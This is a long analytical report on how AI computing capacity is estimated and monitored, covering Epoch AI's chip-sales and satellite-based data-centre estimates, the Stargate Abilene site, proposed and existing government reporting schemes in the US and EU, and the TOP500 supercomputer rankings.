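Part of the recent growth comes from faster chips rather than more of them. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's January data show almost the same number for the third quarter of 2025, but the computing power of quarterly shipments grew 2.5-fold over that year.

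### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing chip sales among buyers. It assigns Trainium chips to Amazon and, up to the end of 2025, all TPUs to Google. Nvidia's sales are harder to divide. The company tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia.

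Epoch AI then compares the results with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than before. That seemed unlikely during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%. Using this method, it estimates that the five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

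The imports database uses customs records to add data on location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States.

Server revenue is little help in identifying who uses the chips, because companies that rent their compute, such as OpenAI, do not appear among the server buyers. However, OpenAI has disclosed power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the latest figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's fleet has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at the time.

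The researchers also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental price of a GPU. This gave 1.64 million, 6% less than the first method. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. The agreement for 2025 is encouraging, since an error in estimating Nvidia's chip mix would not affect the second method in the same way.

The evidence for other developers is thinner. Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, its competitor, estimated Anthropic's power capacity. Google does not reveal how much of its compute goes to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts DeepMind's compute at 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI probably had more compute than DeepMind, but these data are not enough to be sure.

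### Measuring a data centre from outside

The site method starts with finding data centres, which Epoch AI does through news reports, company announcements, other databases and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the area for buildings that looked like Amazon's site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

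Cooling is the most useful of these, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. The researchers took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the size and number of the fans. They count the units in an image and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

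facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts.

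Most estimates are less precise than this. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though it tuned the model on some of the same cases it used to measure the errors. The estimates also depend on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they realised was unrealistic for its size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no visible cooling fans, so the model cannot estimate their power.

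Permits fill some of the gaps. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the total capacity is a rough guide to peak demand, although this is becoming less true of the largest sites.

The last step is to get from power to computing capacity:

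number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of the server and the other computing equipment in the building. The researchers often do not know which chips are inside, so they assume the owner installed whatever it had been buying a quarter earlier, according to the ownership data.

Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any in Epoch AI's database, at 1,037 megawatts. Yet SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 36% more computing power with 946 megawatts. Amazon uses Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips.

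### A worked example: Stargate Abilene

Oracle owns the chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* follows the site from May 2024, when land clearing began for the first two of eight buildings. In a satellite image from 26 September 2025, the first building looks finished, with many cars neatly parked, while trucks and construction equipment remain at the second. A few days later Crusoe, the company building the site, announced that the first phase was live.

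Crusoe had put the IT power of each building at 103 megawatts. A GB200 uses about 1,833 watts including its share of the server, according to Epoch AI, and other equipment adds another 14%, which makes 2,090 watts. The number of chips in a building is therefore:

103,000,000 ÷ 2,090 ≈ 49,300 chips

49,300 × 2.53 ≈ 125,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI gives 127,000 H100-equivalents per building and 1.02 million for all eight, with 824 megawatts of IT power. It thinks the site also has some of the newer B300s, which use more power for the same 8-bit speed. A building with only B300s would have about 118,000 H100-equivalents.

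The power figure would be less certain without Crusoe's help. Epoch AI compared six sources for each building's total power, including its own cooling model. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147.

Company statements were also important for the dates. In late July 2026, Buildings 5 to 8 had roofs, but the researchers could not tell whether any were working. On 10 September, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a total of 618 megawatts, an average of 103 megawatts each. Epoch AI then counted Buildings 5 and 6 as operational.

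Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8. Epoch AI estimated that both would be running by 1 November, because in March Building 8 looked about as complete as Building 3 had seven months before its expected start. A quarter of the site's listed computing power depends on that comparison.

Unlike sales data, site data can also reveal capacity long before anyone installs the chips, but the dates are uncertain. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Abilene would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. In September 2026, its six working buildings totalled about 880 megawatts.

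### From a list of supercomputers to a map of sites

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors from Epoch AI compiled a dataset of about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They ran automated web searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer", used a language model to pick out the machines mentioned in the results, and added entries from existing lists, including the TOP500. They then looked up each machine's chips, owner and location by hand. To qualify, a machine needed at least 1% of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputer at the time.

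In the dataset, the performance of the leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year, about half of it from more chips and half from better ones. Their hardware cost and power needs each roughly doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. If these trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

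These trends are more reliable than the dataset's totals. Measuring a trend in the largest machines requires good information on only the top ten at each date, while a total requires information on all machines, and the dataset had only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Companies also differed in how much they revealed. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the dataset included 43% of Meta's capacity but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Outsiders cannot check the entries for China's machines, because the researchers rounded the figures and removed the names, partly out of fear that more publicity would make the owners more secretive.

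Epoch AI has since deprecated the dataset and directs readers to its data-centre database instead, mainly because the old method relied on what companies and journalists chose to publish. The new method uses images and permits, which let researchers check capacity and construction themselves. It also needed fewer entries to cover a similar share of the world's compute. At launch, the database's 13 American sites held about 15% of that compute. By late November 2026, according to Epoch AI, it had 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

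### How independent are the estimates?

A sceptic could object that much of this work uses the same information as the market trackers. The Nvidia count starts with Nvidia's revenue, and many of its prices come from analysts at firms such as SemiAnalysis and HSBC. Its breakdown by customer comes from Bloomberg and Omdia. The Huawei count is based entirely on other people's estimates. Even the supercomputer dataset's coverage of China was judged against a figure from IDC. If the analysts all make the same mistake about the price of a GB200, Epoch AI's total will contain it too.

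The databases also depend on one another. The site estimates use ownership data to infer chip types, while the ownership data use site estimates for xAI and, in part, for Amazon. Epoch AI says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data. But errors can still spread between the databases, as happened when the estimate for two Amazon sites inflated the total Trainium2 count.

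Epoch AI's defenders can reply that using public accounts differs from copying a market estimate, because Nvidia's revenue is a reported figure and anyone can inspect the assumptions used to convert it into a chip count. When Amazon published its total, the researchers could see which assumption was wrong and replace it. Epoch AI has also disclosed mistakes voluntarily. In April 2026, it reported that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice in its ownership data, inflating the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

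This reply is convincing on openness but only partly convincing on independence. For the world total, Epoch AI mainly offers a more detailed and transparent reading of financial data, so its agreement with a market tracker is not confirmation from a separate source. The site estimates are more independent, because cooling towers are visible in images whether or not their owner publishes accounts. But the images show only how much power a building can use, and the researchers usually need a company's statement or their own sales estimates to work out which chips are using it.

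## The case for compulsory reporting

Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips made little difference to the world total, but a regulator could not have relied on it to check whether Amazon had complied with a rule, whereas Amazon knew the correct number. Chip owners and cloud companies also know where their machines are, who rents them and for how long. Supporters of compulsory reporting therefore argue that governments should require these companies to report this information and penalise those that refuse or lie.

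### Why enforcement needs names

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical law that requires safety measures whenever a company trains a frontier model. A court can penalise a company for breaking this law only if someone finds out. Public information roughly shows a regulator which companies have enough compute to be worth watching, but Sastry and colleagues consider it too coarse for much more. A list of data centres and their owners helps more, but it still misses most developers, because they rent their chips remotely. The regulator therefore has to ask cloud companies who their large customers are, and may then need to know what those customers are running.

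Each of these facts is harder for outsiders to find than the one before. A market-research firm cannot make a cloud company name its customers, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer the information. A legal duty to answer would address this, but it also needs penalties for false answers.

Bad estimates can also cause harm between countries. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Cold War "missile gap", in which mistaken estimates of Soviet missile capabilities created political pressure for the United States to build up its own. Governments that guess at each other's AI compute could make the same mistake.

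The paper's 19 authors disagree about which policies are desirable. They list required reporting as one option among several and accept that public data are useful for forecasting, so the claim that only compulsory reporting will do goes further than the paper. Their argument is most convincing on who uses AI compute and for what, but it gives a forecaster who needs only the total amount of compute and its growth little reason to wait for a law.

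### What a cloud company can report

Cloud companies are well placed to report because they bill by the chip and the hour. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that they keep records for regulators, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. From its billing data, a provider can estimate the most compute a customer could have used:

compute budget = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

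Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach). At the H100's peak 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough. With either number of chips, each provider would have only a few customers to report.

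The budget is an upper limit on the size of a training run, because a customer with enough chips for one huge run may have used them for twenty small ones, or to answer queries with a finished model. A provider could distinguish these uses by power draw and network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data. In a test on more than 3,000 AI workloads, researchers' software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs was running. Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would hold on commercial clusters, because researchers ran most of the test workloads themselves. Even one error in 20 may be too many if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer.

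A customer could also try to stay under a threshold by training one model in stages with several providers, as criminals split bank deposits to avoid automatic reports. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the computing speed available to each customer as well as the total number of operations. A customer renting 40,000 H100s for a month would then attract attention even if it later moved to another provider.

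If developers and cloud companies both report, a regulator can compare their answers. This would work well for developers that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but badly for Google and Meta, which train models on their own chips and so would file both reports themselves. Heim and colleagues would require companies to count internal use as if an outside customer had rented the chips. That would keep internal use from going unreported, but the regulator would still have to rely on the company's own account.

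### The American duty that never took effect

The United States came close to having a register of large AI clusters. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of powerful models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. The cluster reports had to include each cluster's location and total computing power. The initial definition covered clusters in a single data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

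The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand records and sworn testimony to study industries that matter to national defence. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The act generally prohibits publishing the answers, so outsiders cannot judge how complete or accurate they were.

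BIS proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Companies would notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which companies would have to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

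BIS did not specify the numerical precision for the cluster threshold, so it could mean about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or 100,000 at 16 bits. BIS expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies. By late 2026, a single building at Stargate Abilene, with 127,000 H100-equivalents, would have passed the threshold at either precision.

This would have been a good way to find the largest training projects, but it would have measured total capacity poorly. A company could own 400,000 H100s in ten unconnected clusters of 40,000 each, and no cluster would pass the threshold if its performance were counted in 8-bit operations. The topics BIS listed for its questions mostly concerned how companies trained their models, who held the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the models performed in safety tests. They did not include the names of a cluster's customers.

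BIS did not issue a final rule before Biden left office, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer from the advocacy group ARI. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, immediately halting its requirements for AI developers, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. No federal duty on cluster owners has replaced it.

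### Europe's register of data centres

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators to report on their data centres, though the EU designed this duty to save energy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The duty applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, according to a guide from the trade association EUDCA. The Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) lists the required information, beginning with the site's name, owner and operator. Market trackers do not publish these details, and satellite images cannot show them.

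The first reports were due by 15 September 2024. Although reporting was a legal duty, only about 770 data centres took part, roughly 36% of an estimated total of more than 2,000 eligible sites, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

Part of the reason may be that the system was new. A month before the deadline, most member states had not written the directive into national law (Inside Energy & Environment, *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU*, 2024). The Commission's regulation applied anyway, and operators without a national system had to report directly to the Commission. Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres, also complained of several shortcomings in the process and called for changes to the regulation and the database.

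A response rate of 36% makes the totals hard to use. The rate counts sites, so the share of computing capacity reported could be much higher or lower, depending on whether the large operators responded. Growth rates would also be wrong while participation is changing. If the response rate rose to 50% the next year and the new sites were similar in size to the old ones, reported capacity would grow by 39% even if no one had added any.

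The scheme also collects little about computing equipment. Operators have to report the capacity of equipment only if they installed it after 6 June 2024, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, so the first reports, which covered 2023, did not have to include this information. The omission matters less for AI each year because newer chips make up most of the stock.

The EU is still changing its rules. In December 2025 the industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) responded to recommendations for revising the reporting scheme. The European Commission (2026) has drafted another regulation that would rate the sustainability of data centres.

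### Counting American data centres by their electricity

The US government has no comparable register, so Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has to model the country's data-centre electricity use. The lack of primary data also affects other research. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) notes that estimates of the energy used by one query to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, and calls on Congress to make reporting mandatory.

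The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began with three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, which it announced on 25 March (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data centre, including its electricity use, servers and cooling. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April, EIA (2026) explained that the pilots had to be voluntary under the approval it was using. A few days later, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Warren's office, announced that EIA planned a mandatory survey.

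On 27 November, EIA proposed an annual national survey of data centres designed for at least one megawatt of IT power, and it expects 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The first survey would take place in 2027 and cover 2026. Comments are open until 26 January 2027. EIA's notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer, so the promise of a mandatory survey has not yet been fulfilled.

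Electricity suppliers may have to report too. Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would require EIA to include computing sites in an existing survey form, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). It also reports that federal energy regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to list customers using 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts could power about 25,000 accelerators. A government could compare the utility's figure with the data-centre operator's.

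The American and European schemes have very different thresholds. The table converts them into AI compute, assuming that an energy-reporting site contains only GB200s, with the same power use per chip as at Stargate Abilene:

| Scheme | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reports, proposed in 2024 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000–100,000 | Never took effect |
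| EU data-centre reports | 500 kilowatts of IT power | About 600 | In force, with changes under discussion |
| EIA survey, proposed in 2026 | 1 megawatt of IT power | About 1,200 | Open for comment |

The energy schemes would cover nearly every site that matters for AI, along with many that run only websites or company software. But officials cannot tell from electricity use alone which chips a site contains or who is renting them. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, which would help an electricity planner much more than an official looking for one cluster.

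### What reporting costs

The direct burden of reporting is small. BIS estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time. EIA puts the cost of its survey at about $1.2 million a year, with each response taking just under nine hours. Neither burden is a serious objection for a company that spends billions of dollars on a cluster. But as companies use more compute, a fixed threshold would apply to more of them, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that identity checks on cloud customers could eventually slow down much of the AI industry.

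Confidentiality is a bigger problem. AI developers often share details of their training runs with only a few employees, and cloud companies reveal little about the location and capacity of their large data centres. A regulator that collected this information in one place would create an attractive target for spies. Sastry and colleagues point out that reporting companies could be harmed even without a hack, since an official might later take a job with a competitor.

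Regulators can reduce this risk by asking for less information and by keeping the answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires. But forecasters and independent researchers would learn nothing from reports that only officials could read, so they would still need market trackers and outside estimates. The public also could not check the government's conclusions.

National laws also have limited reach. The BIS proposal covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A US law could cover most of the world's AI compute because American hyperscalers own it, but it could not make Huawei report its customers in China, where outside estimates are weakest. Heim and colleagues warn that if only some countries impose reporting rules, AI companies may move their work to countries without them.

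Delay is an even bigger problem. Biden's order was revoked less than 15 months after it was issued, and BIS never issued a final rule. If the capacity added each quarter grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have tripled in that time. In Europe, the Commission published its analysis of the 2023 data in June 2025, 18 months after the data ended. At the same growth rate, quarterly additions would have roughly quadrupled by then. An annual survey can provide a reliable benchmark for correcting faster estimates, but it cannot replace them.

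Governments also reverse policy. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on worldwide permits for AI chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A reporting rule would be exposed to the same politics. A market tracker with a 20-year series has an advantage in continuity, even if its definitions have shifted.

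### Whether hardware totals are worth regulating

Even a complete and accurate register would mostly count hardware, which may be a poor guide to danger. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The same stock of chips can therefore do far more each year, and a hardware total would not show the change.

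These examples concern the cost of running a model, and training costs may fall at a different rate. If they fell just as fast, a model that took 38,000 H100s to train in 90 days would take about 2,900 after one year and 225 after two. A site with only those 225 chips would be too small for any of the schemes in the table.

Sastry and colleagues accept much of this objection. They expect better algorithms and cheaper chips to make compute gradually harder to govern, and say that any method of splitting a training run among many small data centres would do the same. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the general threshold in Biden's order. The order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might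 help someone design a weapon.

Other risks arise after training. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had released publicly. A thief who copied a leading model's weights could run the model on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. A register of large clusters would not detect either case.

They reply that efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. A better algorithm makes it cheaper to match last year's best model, but a company with a huge cluster can use the same algorithm to build an even better one. The compute used to train the largest models has kept growing rapidly. As long as extra compute keeps producing more capable models, new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in a few very large projects, where a regulator can find them.

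Compulsory reporting above a compute threshold gives the regulator a head start, though perhaps a short one. If costs fall 13-fold a year, an ability that first costs $100 million to develop will cost under $8 million a year later and about $600,000 the year after. A government could use that time to test the model and prepare defences, but it could not expect a compute threshold to keep others from developing the ability permanently.

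The reply therefore supports reporting on the largest clusters and training runs much better than it supports regulating a national or world total. A country's total could double because one company built a cluster for a record training run or because a thousand companies bought a few servers each, and a regulator would have a specific company to question only in the first case. The total is still useful for judging how widely AI can be used, since the compute available to run a model limits how many copies can run at once and how fast they work.

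Even the case for watching the largest projects depends on two conditions that could change. If extra compute stopped producing much better models, smaller developers could catch up with the leaders. And if companies learned to train leading models across many small sites, each site could stay below the reporting threshold.

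## Do supercomputer rankings still include the largest AI machines?

Most owners of very large AI clusters do not take part in the TOP500, which is voluntary. The list has published details of individual machines since 1993, including their owners, which freely available market figures omit, and test results, which satellite images cannot show.

### How a machine gets onto the list

Operators submit their HPL results through the TOP500 website. In the test, the machine solves n linear equations with n unknowns, using 64-bit numbers. The operator chooses n, usually large enough to fill most of the machine's memory. The calculation takes about ⅔n³ operations, so the score, called Rmax, is:

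Rmax = ⅔n³ ÷ running time

The ranking's data file (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) lists a problem size, n, of 37.6 million for LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place. Solving a problem of that size takes 3.6 × 10²² operations, or about four and a half hours at LineShine's score of 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second). Eagle, a Microsoft cluster, solved a smaller problem in about 33 minutes. Engineers also need time for trial runs, but the time required would not stop a large AI company that wanted to take part.

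The list ranks machines by Rmax, their tested speed. It also gives Rpeak, their theoretical speed, which TOP500 (2026) calculates from the advertised clock rate. LineShine reached 80% of its Rpeak and Eagle 66%. Maximus-02, owned by the cloud company Core42, reached only 45%, so an analyst who relied on its specifications would overestimate its tested speed by a factor of 2.2.

Owners can also report a machine's power use, but many leave this field blank. Of the ten fastest machines in June 2026, only Eagle has no power figure. Microsoft gives no power figure for any of its eight clusters in the top 300.

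The TOP500's main strength is that anyone can check it. A new edition comes out free every June and November and lists each machine's chips, location and score. Researchers can use it to follow one machine for years or see which chips a country's national laboratories have bought.

The results have some gaps. Four Microsoft clusters in different regions have exactly the same score, 16.59 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s), so Microsoft probably tested one and used its result for all four. Some owners also hide their names. The June list identifies the owner of two machines only as a "Software Company" in the United States, and the owner of several others only as a "Government".

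### The fewest new machines ever, in a record year for servers

The November 2026 edition of the TOP500 list had 27 new machines, the lowest number ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500. The top ten did not change. Yet IDC was reporting record server revenue at the time.

The fastest newcomer, HANGANG at a South Korean public research institute, entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s, according to *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) from the Russian trade site ServerNews. The combined performance of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. Over the full year it rose by 31%, and almost half of that came from LineShine. By contrast, the world's AI compute would more than double in 2026 at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates. Extrapolating AI compute from the TOP500 total would therefore give an estimate that is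 far too low.

Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the lack of newcomers to AI data centres, which are taking up new hardware while traditional supercomputers wait. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, had already argued in June that slow performance growth was due much more to budgets than to technology. The two explanations are compatible, since a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy less when AI companies bid up the price of memory and chips. The slowdown had also started earlier, as The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) described the November 2025 edition as the weakest for new machines since mid-2024, when the site began to analyse newcomers separately.

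Most of the companies behind the server boom do not submit results. In June 2026, public laboratories, universities and computing centres owned 13 of the 20 fastest ranked machines, oil companies owned three and cloud companies owned four. Google, Meta and Oracle do not appear in the top 300 under their own names. Amazon appears once, at rank 190 on the TOP500, because a customer, Descartes Labs, ran the test on rented Amazon servers without accelerators.

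### Eagle and other commercial machines

Eagle, in Microsoft's cloud, is the best example of a large AI cluster that still appears in the rankings. It ranked seventh in June 2026, with 561.2 petaflop/s from about 14,400 H100s. But its date in the data file is 2023, and Microsoft's entries since then have been much smaller. Reindeer, which uses the newer H200 chip, has only about 960 of them. The eight Microsoft clusters in the top 300 add up to about 18,500 H100-equivalents, less than 0.1% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. A monitor can learn from these entries that Microsoft had at least one large cluster in 2023, but almost nothing about what it has built since.

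Smaller cloud companies are more willing than hyperscalers to submit their machines. TOP500 lists a cluster of almost 5,000 H200s from the neocloud Nebius at rank 15, and three clusters from the Japanese company SoftBank in the top 30. Nvidia has entered several of its own machines. These companies may see a good rank as a way to advertise their computing capacity, which hyperscalers have little need to do. Advertising would not explain why the oil company Eni has two machines in the top ten.

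Some HPC specialists would prefer the list to exclude cloud machines. When Morgan analyses it, he leaves out entries from cloud and telecom companies, most of them Chinese, because he thinks they do no real HPC work and skew the list away from its purpose. But for someone monitoring AI, the cloud companies' accelerator clusters are the most interesting entries, and the list includes too few of them.

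Cozma (2026) asks in *TOP500 at ISC’26* why the really large AI machines are missing from the list, citing Colossus 2, which has more than 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. SoftBank's newest listed cluster, CHIE-4, has 4,088 Blackwell B200 chips and scored 135.4 petaflop/s, or about 33 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, Colossus 2's 550,000 chips would reach about 18 exaflop/s, almost as much as all 500 machines on the June list combined.

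That is an upper limit, because a larger machine usually loses more time to communication between chips. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, also has very little hardware for 64-bit arithmetic. A cluster of B300s could therefore be one of the best in the world for AI and still do badly on HPL, which gives its owner another reason not to run the test.

### China's absence and return

China once had more machines on the TOP500 list than any other country. In November 2021 it had 173 and the United States had 149, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Latest Supercomputer Already Drops in Ranking*. By 2026 China had 18, ranking seventh, and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

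The list has room for only 500 machines, so older ones drop out as faster ones come in. If a country's operators stop submitting machines, its count falls with each edition, even if every machine is still running. China's lower count therefore does not mean that it switched off 155 supercomputers.

Chinese centres kept building large machines during these years. Morgan describes two: OceanLight in Qingdao, with a theoretical speed of about 1.5 exaflop/s, and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, a 2.05 exaflop/s machine. Their operators never officially submitted results, and Morgan suspects that China has several more machines of this size. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) also noted that China was known to have several such machines but no longer took part. The list then included only four machines that had reached one exaflop/s on HPL, three of them American and one German.

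On 23 June 2026, LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list in first place. Its score of 2.198 exaflop/s was more than 20% above that of El Capitan, the American machine that had been first. No Chinese machine had led the list since 2017. A team under Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University developed LineShine, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). It has no accelerators and uses 45,360 Chinese-designed processors. Morgan attributes the processor design to the Shenzhen centre and Huawei.

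TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) calls the machine "previously unlisted", but it is not clear how much earlier it could have been listed. The data file gives its year as 2025. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) says a second building phase, from April to mid-June, expanded LineShine to around 47,000 processors. The complete machine may therefore have been only weeks old when it took first place. Some details were already public, since Cozma reproduces a diagram of its processor from a technical paper of May 2026.

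OceanLight and Tianhe-3A are better evidence that a machine missing from the list may still exist, because OceanLight is several years old and neither has ever appeared on it. The list can also change suddenly when an operator decides to submit a machine. Its combined performance rose by 3.74 exaflop/s in June, and LineShine alone accounted for 59% of that. A chart of performance by country would show a sharp rise for China within six months, but part of that rise came from a change in what its operators chose to disclose.

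China's return has been limited so far. The November edition includes a new China Telecom machine with processors and accelerators from the Chinese companies Hygon and MetaX, but TOP500 noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

### Why the fastest machine on the list is not the best one for AI

A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits, and a common 16-bit format has about three. Scientists who simulate the weather or a nuclear explosion often need the extra digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, so AI chips use most of their circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which HPL does not measure.

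The TOP500 organisers also publish results for a second test, HPL-MxP, which comes closer to AI work. The machine solves the same kind of equations as in HPL, but in a different way:

1. It does most of the calculation at low precision, for example with 16-bit numbers, and gets a rough solution.
2. It checks at higher precision how far this solution is from satisfying the equations.
3. It uses the difference to correct the solution, and repeats the check until the answer is as accurate as in HPL.

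LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s on this test, which put it in fourth place. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives the results for the ten best machines, including these:

| Machine | HPL rank | HPL, exaflop/s | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 1 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan (United States) | 2 | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 5 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
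| Fugaku (Japan) | 9 | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 21 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

LineShine, which has no accelerators, is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. Fugaku, which also has none, is much faster than CHIE-4 on HPL but clearly slower on HPL-MxP.

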